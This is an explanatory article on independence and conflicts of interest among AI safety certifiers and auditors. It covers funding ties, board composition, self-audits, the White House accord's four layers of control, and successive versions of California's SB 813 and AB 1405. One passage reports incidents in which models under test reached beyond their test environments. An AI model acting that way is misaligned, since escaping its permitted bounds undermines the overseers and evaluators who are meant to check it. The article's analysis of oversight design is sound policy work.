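# Conflicts of interest in AI safety certification: funding, boards and self-audits of independence

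## What an AI safety certifier does and what independence means

An AI safety certifier is an outside body that examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and issues a certificate, an audit opinion or a published assessment. Developers also test their own models, often at length, but a certifier adds a second judgment from someone who did not build the product. Certifiers include accounting and cybersecurity firms, consultancies and small research non-profits. Many of them rely on AI companies for fees, donations, staff or access to models, so readers have reason to ask how free the certifier was to reach different findings.

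NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argues for outside evaluation because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Companies also tend to keep their internal results private. The agency was wary of forcing companies to disclose these results, since that may make their self-examination less rigorous. On this view, internal testing and outside evaluation serve different purposes, and public trust depends on outside evaluation.

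### Certification, audit, evaluation and accreditation

A certifier checks a system against a fixed list of requirements and issues a certificate if the system meets them. AIUC-1, for example, is a certification for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, head of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 with technical tests of the agents and repeats the tests every quarter as the risks change.

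An audit checks whether an organisation's practices meet stated criteria. In a SOC 2 examination, for example, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes broader audits for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, covering how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. It grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels providing more confidence in the findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

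Evaluation is the loosest of these terms. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and there may be no pass mark. The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models before October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of an employee. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

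An accreditor examines a certifier and formally recognizes it as competent and impartial. Schellman, for instance, sells what it calls accredited AI assurance, meaning that another body has examined Schellman. The accreditor does not test the AI system, so its approval of a certifier is not a judgment about any model.

Put together, these roles form a chain:

> developer → certifier → accreditor → public

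The developer supplies evidence and, very often, a fee. The certifier tests the evidence and reports the results. The accreditor checks how the certifier works. The public (customers, regulators and people the system affects) relies on the certifier and the accreditor because it cannot repeat their work. Older industries already have someone in each of these roles. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and finds that in cybersecurity for US nuclear power, public bodies both judge the evidence and audit the auditors.

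Accreditation of certifiers is still underdeveloped in AI. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements* lists certification of AI auditors among the things the field has yet to develop, and quotes a call for licensing, ethical standards, peer review and inspection. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan by the researcher Deborah Raji for a national oversight board that would certify auditors, set audit standards and supervise the auditors' work.

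### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a certifier's judgment, whether or not it has done so. Critics can therefore point out a certifier's conflict without accusing it of a dishonest finding, and defending the finding does not remove the conflict.

Independence has two senses: independence in fact, which is freedom from bias in the judgment itself, and independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the judgment. Governance Authority's *Independence and Objectivity*, a glossary entry for internal auditors, makes a similar distinction in different terms. It defines objectivity as an individual's state of mind and independence as mainly a property of the organisation, reflected in things like reporting lines.

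Rules on independence deal mostly with appearance, because outsiders can read a contract, a list of donors or a shareholder register but can't inspect an assessor's state of mind. Such rules will sometimes exclude an assessor who would have been fair, and they will miss undocumented biases, such as an assessor's private admiration for the people whose work is under review.

A certifier also needs resources, competence and access to evidence, which Stein and colleagues list alongside independence. An evaluator with no ties to a developer but no access to its models would be of little use. Much of the difficulty in AI certification arises because the developer controls this access, and the more access an evaluator has, the more it depends on the developer's goodwill.

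### Five threats to independence

The international code of ethics for accountants sorts threats to independence into five kinds: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. All five also apply to AI safety certification.

The plainest threat to independence is self-interest, where a certifier has a financial or other stake in the result. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. A harsh report could put a contract like that at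 risk. In Stein and colleagues' scheme, auditors chosen by the company they assess have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again, while auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to show quality. These are idealised types from the auditing literature, and the nine case studies did not measure how well each kind of auditor performs.

Self-review arises when a certifier has to judge its own earlier work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, then tests them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. This is a problem even if nobody pays the firm for a favourable result, because people are poor at finding flaws in what they built.

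Advocacy means that the certifier has taken up the client's cause. Part of Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI. If its consultants recommended Claude, Anthropic's model, to a customer while their colleagues were testing Claude for dangerous behaviour, a bad result would embarrass the firm with both Anthropic and the customer. This case is hypothetical, but any large consultancy that both sells and evaluates AI will have to keep the two kinds of work separate.

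Familiarity means a relationship so long or so close that the certifier becomes too sympathetic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre, Constellation, which also houses some AI company staff. Critics know these facts only because METR volunteered them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. The comparison is a fair test of whether METR appears independent, but it does not establish that any METR finding was wrong.

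Intimidation covers any pressure on an evaluator, whether applied or only anticipated. When an evaluator reports a serious security flaw, the developer may dispute it or want a narrower scope. Desai has this situation in mind when she calls bad news the real test of oversight. The developer's power to end the relationship can have the same effect even if the developer never mentions it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak here because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

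Gyges wrote in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic announced terms that meet part of the objection. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions and Anthropic has no veto, although EconoTimes notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The right to publish protects findings METR has already reached, but does not by itself protect METR's access the following year.

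### Independent of the company, or of the industry?

People who argue about whether an AI evaluator is independent often mean different things by "independent", either free of the company it assesses or free of the AI industry as a whole.

Anthropic's October statement addresses independence from the company being evaluated. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in that company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is reasonable, but a certifier could satisfy it while getting all its income from the AI industry. Suppose a certifier earns its income in equal parts from eight developers. It could survive losing any one of them, so it may well be tough on each. But it would risk all its income by telling all eight that their shared method of testing is inadequate. Anthropic also says that it is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which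 runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face may have no stake in Anthropic, but it is an AI company whose business depends on people continuing to build and use AI.

Conversely, a university group might take nothing from AI companies except one large grant from the developer it is assessing. That would leave it nearly independent of the industry but not at all independent of the developer. A certifier that depends on funding from a developer's rival would pass the narrow test, since it has no tie to the company under assessment, but it would have an obvious reason to find fault.

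Which kind of independence matters more depends on the certifier's task. When a certifier judges a single product, ties to the product's maker are the main concern. When it writes standards or judges whether developers in general are moving too fast, ties to the industry matter more, and a certifier can pass every company-by-company check and still share the industry's interests. The disclosure about METR's social ties concerns AI companies in general, so a rule about Anthropic's equity or fees would not cover those ties.

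### The White House accord

These distinctions became more pressing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments.

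The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. In the meantime, the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

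Its substance is four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The accord gave no dates for any of them. Those came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and the White House published a set of commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them, and they fit the four layers as follows. (The December list has SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.)

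| Layer | What the accord asks of each company | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
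| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The third layer is the certifier's. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended, so controls that are too weak for the danger could still pass. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers don't mention any reader outside the company.

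The timing is another difficulty, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The wording also changes slightly. The accord refers to an independent external auditor or evaluator. In the White House's December statement, quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That report uses "independent" only for the board committee. This may only be shorthand, since the accord still stands. But an auditor can be external without being independent, since any outside firm a company hires is external.

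Desai had raised the underlying problem a month earlier, in November. She wrote that the accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts, open methods and independent review of their quality.

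Desai's firm sells the accredited assurance that she recommends, as a note above her article states. Rules on qualifications would favour firms that already hold them. A-LIGN, another assessment firm, also asked for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary published three days later by Federal News Network. The firm openly acknowledges the commercial benefit of a credible market, which protects careful auditors from competitors who would undercut them.

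Her interest is a reason to be careful with the remedy, but it has little bearing on the diagnosis, because anyone can check that the four layers use "independent" without defining it. Anthropic, one of the signatories, had made a similar admission before the accord existed. When it announced its arrangement with Accenture on 18 September, it said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

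### An order for the checks

The accord includes no test of independence, so anyone who wants to rely on a certifier has to apply their own. It helps to examine the evidence in a particular order.

The rules come first because they determine what counts as independence in a given place and who can enforce it. They vary considerably, and California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had certifiers audit their own independence. Fees come next because they are the most direct tie between a certifier and the company it judges. Other money, such as donations, grants and investment, follows, and is more likely to tie a certifier to the industry at large. The board comes after that, since the people who control a certifier can shape its work without paying for any of it. A certifier's declarations about itself, for example under AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, are worth reading only after these,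 when the reader knows what an honest declaration should contain. Checks by outsiders who can inspect the certifier or repeat a sample of its tests come last.

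## How US lawmakers have defined an independent certifier

The White House accord uses "independent" without defining it, but several US legislatures have had to choose a definition. California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, shows the choices best because legislators revised it so often. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists eight amendments between March 2025 and August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The early drafts called for certifiers that were independent of the AI industry, but the final law mainly addresses a certifier's independence from the company it is assessing.

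### The 2025 bill and its self-audit

When McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, it dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records. An amendment in March replaced that text with a system of private AI certifiers, as the successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill called these certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). California's Attorney General would designate one or more MROs for renewable three-year terms, and each would certify the AI models and applications that met its requirements.

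If a certified product injured someone, the defendant could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which would defeat the claim unless there had been intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, describes a company that runs self-driving cars on certified software. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and a pedestrian dies. Under the March text, the pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The certifier's independence therefore mattered a good deal, because a lenient certifier could have left injured people without compensation.

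The bill dealt with independence in three places. In choosing an MRO, the Attorney General had to consider the applicant's "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", along with its staff and its plan for assessing developers. The Attorney General could later revoke the designation if a material change compromised that independence. In the years between, the MRO had to audit itself annually and report the findings to the Attorney General. The self-audit covered:

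- the composition of its board
- whether it had the resources to carry out its plan
- its sources of funding
- the representation of civil society in its evaluation and reporting work

An outsider checking the MRO's independence would probably start with much the same list, but the bill left the MRO to gather and interpret the facts itself.

### What the Judiciary Committee objected to

The committee's analysis noted that the bill set no threshold for independence and listed no factors for judging it. If one applicant got 5% of its income from AI companies and another got 60%, the Attorney General would have had no guidance in the text on whether to accept both, one or neither. Some discretion is useful, since a fixed percentage would miss a certifier that took no industry money but had a board full of industry executives. But applicants could not have known in advance what would disqualify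 them, and anyone who wanted to challenge a designation would have had little basis for doing so. A coalition of consumer and children's groups made a similar complaint and asked for "clear and enforceable definitions".

The committee also found no provision for the Attorney General to monitor an MRO beyond reading its self-audit and annual report. This undermined the power to revoke a designation, because the Attorney General would mostly have relied on the MRO to report its own loss of independence, and an MRO that did so would risk its designation. Several groups doubted that the Attorney General's office had the staff or technical knowledge to do more. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the cost to the state's Department of Justice of designating MROs as "unknown, potentially significant".

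The analysis also noted that MROs would compete for developers' business and could do so by lowering their standards. Better monitoring would not have removed this problem. The committee called the conflict of interest inherent and warned of a "race to the bottom." The liability shield would probably have sped up that race, because developers would have received the same legal protection from any certifier and so had good reason to pick the easiest one.

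The bill's sponsor, meaning the outside group that proposed it, was Fathom, which the committee described as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. The coalition wondered whether anyone in the United States except Fathom could meet the requirements. The bill also required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO, apparently even if no applicant was good enough.

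Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected to apply as a certifier under an independence test that had no threshold, and afterwards to audit itself. That makes the test's vagueness harder to excuse. It is not an argument against private certification, since an organisation that believes in the model might well want to take part in it.

### Boards, donors and the industry's reply

McNerney accepted amendments at the April hearing. One turned the affirmative defence into a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would presume a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Another required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs. To ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", the rules had to include reporting requirements on boards of directors and donors. They also had to require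 transparency about revenue from certification.

The May version of SB 813 went further on boards and donors than any other version. A public official would have written the rules, which would have provided a standard for judging the self-audit. But the legislature left the Attorney General to define "adequate", and it required disclosure of fees but did not restrict them. It also kept the self-audit clause, which the Appropriations Committee's summary of the May version lists unchanged alongside the new rules.

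Industry groups objected to limits on industry's role in MROs. The California Chamber of Commerce worried that excluding industry would lose "vital perspectives" on how to apply requirements at scale. TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that practical standards need the knowledge of people who build the systems, and that an overly academic approach would neglect internal processes such as risk testing.

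The industry had a point about expertise, since much of the knowledge about testing frontier models comes from people who have worked for the companies that build them. But a certifier can consult developers' engineers, or hire former ones, without giving developers seats on its board or depending on their donations. The bill made independence one of several factors for the Attorney General to consider and did not forbid any of these arrangements. The industry's objection would have been stronger against an outright ban.

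In January 2026, McNerney revived SB 813 with new amendments, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. Some commentary wrongly says the bill failed, possibly because the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May 2025, which is how many California bills fail.

### From an outside commission to one with business seats

The January version renamed MROs independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would transfer the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). It also dropped the legal presumption in favour of certified developers.

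The draft would have barred the commission's eight members from working for an AI developer or deployer (a company that puts AI systems into use) and from owning shares in a company whose business was largely AI development, except through a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund. Members would have been paid $100 a day and could not have worked for an IVO for a year after leaving. These terms might have made it hard to recruit people who understood frontier AI, which is a risk of strict independence rules.

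The bill set detailed limits on the people who would approve certifiers, but it was much less strict with the IVOs, the certifiers that would actually deal with developers, and largely left them to examine themselves. They still had to audit their own boards and funding every year, now reporting to the commission. Conflict-of-interest rules for them became optional, because the January text provided only that the commission "may" adopt such rules.

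Fathom defended the model by comparing it with private and semi-private bodies in other fields: the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the cybersecurity frameworks of the US standards agency NIST, and the LEED scheme for green buildings. The first two show that experts can write useful standards outside a legislature, but they are weak comparisons on independence because neither body depends on fees from clients it passes or fails. FASB writes accounting standards but does not audit companies, and NIST is a government agency.

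In June, Sen. Jerry McNerney rewrote the bill again to fit with AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors. The joint announcement from his office, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, describes a commission of "AI industry experts, academics, and public officials" that would create voluntary standards. The new version no longer included the self-audit clause or the ban on commissioners with industry jobs or shares.

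The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis dated 1 July, lists the seven seats:

- a representative of a business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI
- a representative of such a business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic with experience of AI safety research
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers' interests
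- the president of the state's accountancy board
- the Attorney General

(The president of the accountancy board and the Attorney General could each send a designee.)

In January the bill barred anyone with a job at an AI company from the commission, but by June such a job could qualify a person for a seat. The commission would also have written the criteria for designating IVOs, so the AI industry could have had a vote on what counts as an independent certifier. Two of the seven seats would not have given business control, however, and a business that "deploys" AI could be a hospital chain or a supermarket with no stake in any developer.

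In July, the Assembly committee gave the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each, because Encode, an AI advocacy group, had objected that the Governor would appoint too many of the commission's members. It also reserved the accountancy board president's seat for a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance. The commission would also have to consider whether an IVO could identify and manage its own conflicts of interest.

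The Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that industry was shut out, but adding business seats did not satisfy it. It then argued that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which can draw on thousands of experts. This argument about competence is reasonable, but it would apply equally to seven people with no industry ties, so it does little to settle how many of the seats industry should have.

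### Two days in August

On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and gave its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, welcomed the change the next day but still opposed the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026) complained in its letter to McNerney that an IVO would not need any minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. A state designation would lend credibility to firms of very uneven quality. The alliance has its own interest in the matter, since many of its members develop AI and would be assessed, but its list of missing qualifications is accurate.

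Under the strict definition of independence in the 24 August text, an IVO could not have "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assessed. Two days later, legislators removed the word "financial", moved the rest from the definition of an IVO to a list of criteria for the agency to consider, and added a sentence that expressly allows fees.

Under the earlier wording, a certifier that received a large part of its income from one developer would arguably have been financially dependent on that developer and so could not have been an IVO. This might have excluded many small evaluators with only a few possible clients. Under the later wording, these evaluators can qualify, but so can a certifier that could not survive losing a single client, as long as its fee is reasonable for the market and does not depend on the result.

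### The law as signed

The Assembly passed the final text on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed to it the same day with no votes against. It became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. Some summaries of the bill are out of date, so the statute itself is the better source. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for example, places a clean copy of the signed law below a summary that still describes the abandoned commission.

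Under the law, the Government Operations Agency must set application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures, has staff with enough technical expertise, identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the party it assesses.

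Under the conflict-of-interest criterion, an IVO may accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result. The IVO must also ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, a broader requirement that could also cover donations and investments.

The independence criterion rules out operational or management dependence on the assessed party or its affiliates. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of that party's control, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies where appropriate. After the bill passed, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office summarized the requirement in a press release, writing that IVOs must "remain independent from the entities they assess". The law omits the phrase "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which had been in the bill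 from March 2025 until the June rewrite.

Suppose a certifier hired to assess developer A has an executive of developer B as its board chair and developer C as its largest donor. The 2025 bill would have required the Attorney General to consider those ties when judging the certifier's independence from the industry, even though it set no threshold. Under the 2026 law, the certifier could easily meet the independence criterion because it does not depend on A. Its ties to B and C would count only if the agency treated them as conflicts of interest that might undermine the certifier's integrity. The agency could and should do so, since B and C compete with A and also share A's interest in light standards for everyone, but the statute does not require the agency to ask who sits on the board.

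The narrower test, which requires a certifier to be independent only of the developer it assesses, has practical advantages. Almost everyone with the skills to assess a frontier model has some tie to the AI industry, so a strict reading of the 2025 wording could have left California with one independent verification organization (IVO) or none. Independence from the assessed developer is also easier to check, because it concerns one company and one contract. However, the law gives the public little protection against a certifier that is fair to each developer but too close to the industry as a whole.

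The law requires applicants to give the agency enough information to show that they meet the criteria, along with any documentation it needs to verify their applications. Each designated IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must describe changes in governance policies or sources of funding that bear on the IVO's conflicts of interest or independence.

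Because the annual report covers changes, it is useful only if the agency already knows the starting position. If an IVO has had the same developer as its main donor since before it applied, the annual report may never mention it. The agency will therefore need to ask for a full account of funding, ownership and board membership in the application. The phrase "governance policies" is also narrow. It would cover a new policy on board appointments, but might not cover the appointment of a developer's former executive under the old policy. IVOs also decide which changes are relevant, and they may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions in any published version and keep the full text for five years.

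This arrangement is still stronger than the self-audit of 2025. A state agency, not the certifier, sets the criteria and decides whether an applicant meets them. The agency can demand documents, and its suspension procedures must account for misrepresentations in an application and conflicts that impair independence. The law is weaker in one respect, because a designation no longer expires after three years, unless the agency adds a time limit. Like the earlier versions, the law does not require anyone to inspect an IVO or repeat a sample of its assessments.

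The law also doesn't require any company to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California. If a harmed person sues, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California requested in 2025, when they argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards. The audit's limited legal weight also makes the certificate less valuable to a developer, which should weaken the race to the bottom, although the Business Software Alliance feared that companies would still feel pressure to buy audits as a defence.

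### AB 1405 and the individual audit

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, CIO Dive reported. It covers independence in more detail than the other law, because it regulates auditors one engagement at a time. It applies to a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

The law responds to a gap that the Assembly committee described in July. Several California bills had proposed compulsory AI audits, but none with that requirement had become law. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, to what standard, and how to ensure the auditor's independence. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 had similarly argued that it matters even more for an auditor to be independent and bound by professional standards than to be a third party. They called the existing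 AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

The Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several rules on independence:

- An auditor must refuse the work if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
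- It may not audit a system, process or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

These rules deal directly with self-interest and self-review, and the wording on relationships is broad enough to cover some cases of familiarity, possibly including a friendship between a lead auditor and the client's head of safety. They address intimidation only indirectly. Auditors may not stop their own staff from reporting breaches of the law or punish staff who do, which helps an employee whose firm gives in to a client. But the law does not prohibit clients from threatening to take their business elsewhere.

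The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after finishing the audit. The signed law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could apply to the client within days of completing the report. This is a weakness, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to please it during the audit, even without any formal approach. The argument against a waiting period is that qualified people are scarce, and many of them might refuse to become auditors if it closed off a year of jobs in the industry.

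The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and the professional code and standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. For other auditors, the agency may investigate complaints from the public, and it can remove an offender from the registry after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation.

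AB 1405 is weak on disclosure. Auditors must register their business details, accreditations, services and operating procedures, but they do not have to list their owners, directors, donors or major clients. The audit report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. This information would be valuable to the public, but the law gives only the client a right to the report.

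On a plain reading, an IVO that carries out covered audits will also have to register under AB 1405 and follow its rules. But if an IVO tests a model for dangerous abilities and no state law requires that test, only the looser criteria of SB 813 would apply. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, before either law will be in full operation.

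### Other states, Congress and Anthropic's proposal

Other legislatures have taken up outside verification, and TechNet cites their differences as a reason for California to hold off. In its letter in the Assembly committee's analysis, TechNet mentions a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for independent verification organisations in Ohio's HB 628, each with its own process and assumptions. A certifier working in all three states could face three sets of requirements.

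Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly committee, the bill requires developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Each audit report must name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. State officials can obtain the report, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary of the findings, so the public might never see the disclosed conflicts.

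In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in Congress of the Great American AI Act, which also uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO). A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed one twice a year. The Center would set the conflict-of-interest requirements, so the draft postpones defining independence, much as SB 813 does. But it gives the regulator more oversight after licensing, because the Center would receive the audit results and could discipline an IVO or refer a matter to the US Attorney General.

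Anthropic published its own definition the same month, as part of a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, and the Assembly committee quotes it at length. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial interest in the developer" and no major conflicts of interest among the individuals conducting the review. Both parts are narrow because they concern only one developer, and the second covers only the people who do the work. Neither part would clearly cover a developer's executive on the evaluator's board or a donor with investments across the industry.

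It is also unclear whether a fee counts as a financial interest. Anthropic seems somewhat uneasy about fees, because its framework recommends government or pooled funding to keep evaluators "financially independent of any given developer". The framework's proposed rules on access and publication, though, are stricter than those in either California law. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims and its opinion of the redactions. Having to publish its reasoning would make it harder for a biased evaluator to hide a weak assessment, so these duties could partly make up for the loose definition.

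The table compares the main texts, with the May 2025 version of SB 813 included to show what California gave up.

| Text | Fees from the assessed developer | Certifier's board | Disclosure | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, May 2025 version | No limit; certification revenue to be transparent | Annual self-audit, plus reporting rules from the Attorney General | Self-audit findings and annual report to the Attorney General | Attorney General designates for three years and may revoke |
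| SB 813 as signed | Market-rate fees allowed; none tied to results | No specific rule; no management dependence on the assessed party | Annual report on relevant changes in governance policies and funding | State agency verifies applications and may suspend or end a designation |
| AB 1405 as signed | Reasonable pay allowed | No specific rule | Public registry of services, procedures and accreditations, without funding | Public complaints; investigation by the agency or the accountancy board |
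| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Developer hires the IVO; conflict rules left to the federal Center | Left to the Center | Audit results to the Center, which publishes aggregate findings | Center licenses IVOs and may suspend or revoke |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | No financial interest in the developer; pooled or government funding suggested | No specific rule; looks at the individual reviewers | Evaluator publishes its review of the developer's risk report | Standards for evaluators; licensing to be explored |

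Neither California law limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer. A firm that earns 80% of its revenue from a single client could satisfy the fee rules in both, provided the price is reasonable and, under SB 813, the payment does not depend on the result. The Government Operations Agency could add a limit to the criteria it must publish by 2028, since SB 813 requires it to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment.

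## What happens when the assessed company pays the certifier

California's two new laws let the assessed company pay its certifier, and under the White House accord the companies will hire their own auditors. In this client-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays the certifier. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and many environmental auditors already work this way, and economists have measured its effect on some of their findings.

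### When a false pass pays

Suppose a certifier tests a developer's model and concludes that it should fail. If the certifier reports this, the developer may take its business elsewhere. Let V be the value of the future business that the certifier can expect to lose by failing this client. If the certifier passes the model instead, someone may later discover that the pass was false. Let p be the chance of that, and let L be the loss the certifier would then suffer through damages, a lost licence or the departure of other clients. The expected cost of a false pass is p times L, so a certifier that cared only about money would pass the failing model whenever:

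> V > pL

Suppose the client's business is worth $2 million to the certifier (V), and the certifier would lose $20 million if a false pass were discovered (L). If the chance of discovery is 5%, a false pass costs the certifier $1 million on average and protects $2 million of business, so the certifier comes out $1 million ahead. If the chance is 15%, the average cost is $3 million and the certifier ends up $1 million behind. The certifier breaks even when the chance of discovery is V divided by L, or 10%.

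Few certifiers would do this calculation, and many would refuse to act on the answer. But the inequality describes a pressure that people can give way to without noticing. It also helps in working out what a particular rule would change.

A ban on payment tied to the result, like the one in SB 813, would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a pass. If the bonus were $500,000, the certifier would have $2.5 million to gain, and the break-even chance of discovery would be 12.5%. The ban would bring that chance back to 10%, but it would leave V in place, because V comes from contracts not yet signed. The developer could still pay this year's fee in full, whatever the result, and hire another certifier next year.

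V can also exceed the value of one client's account. A certifier known for leniency will attract other companies that want a pass, but it may lose business from companies it has never tested if it becomes known for strictness.

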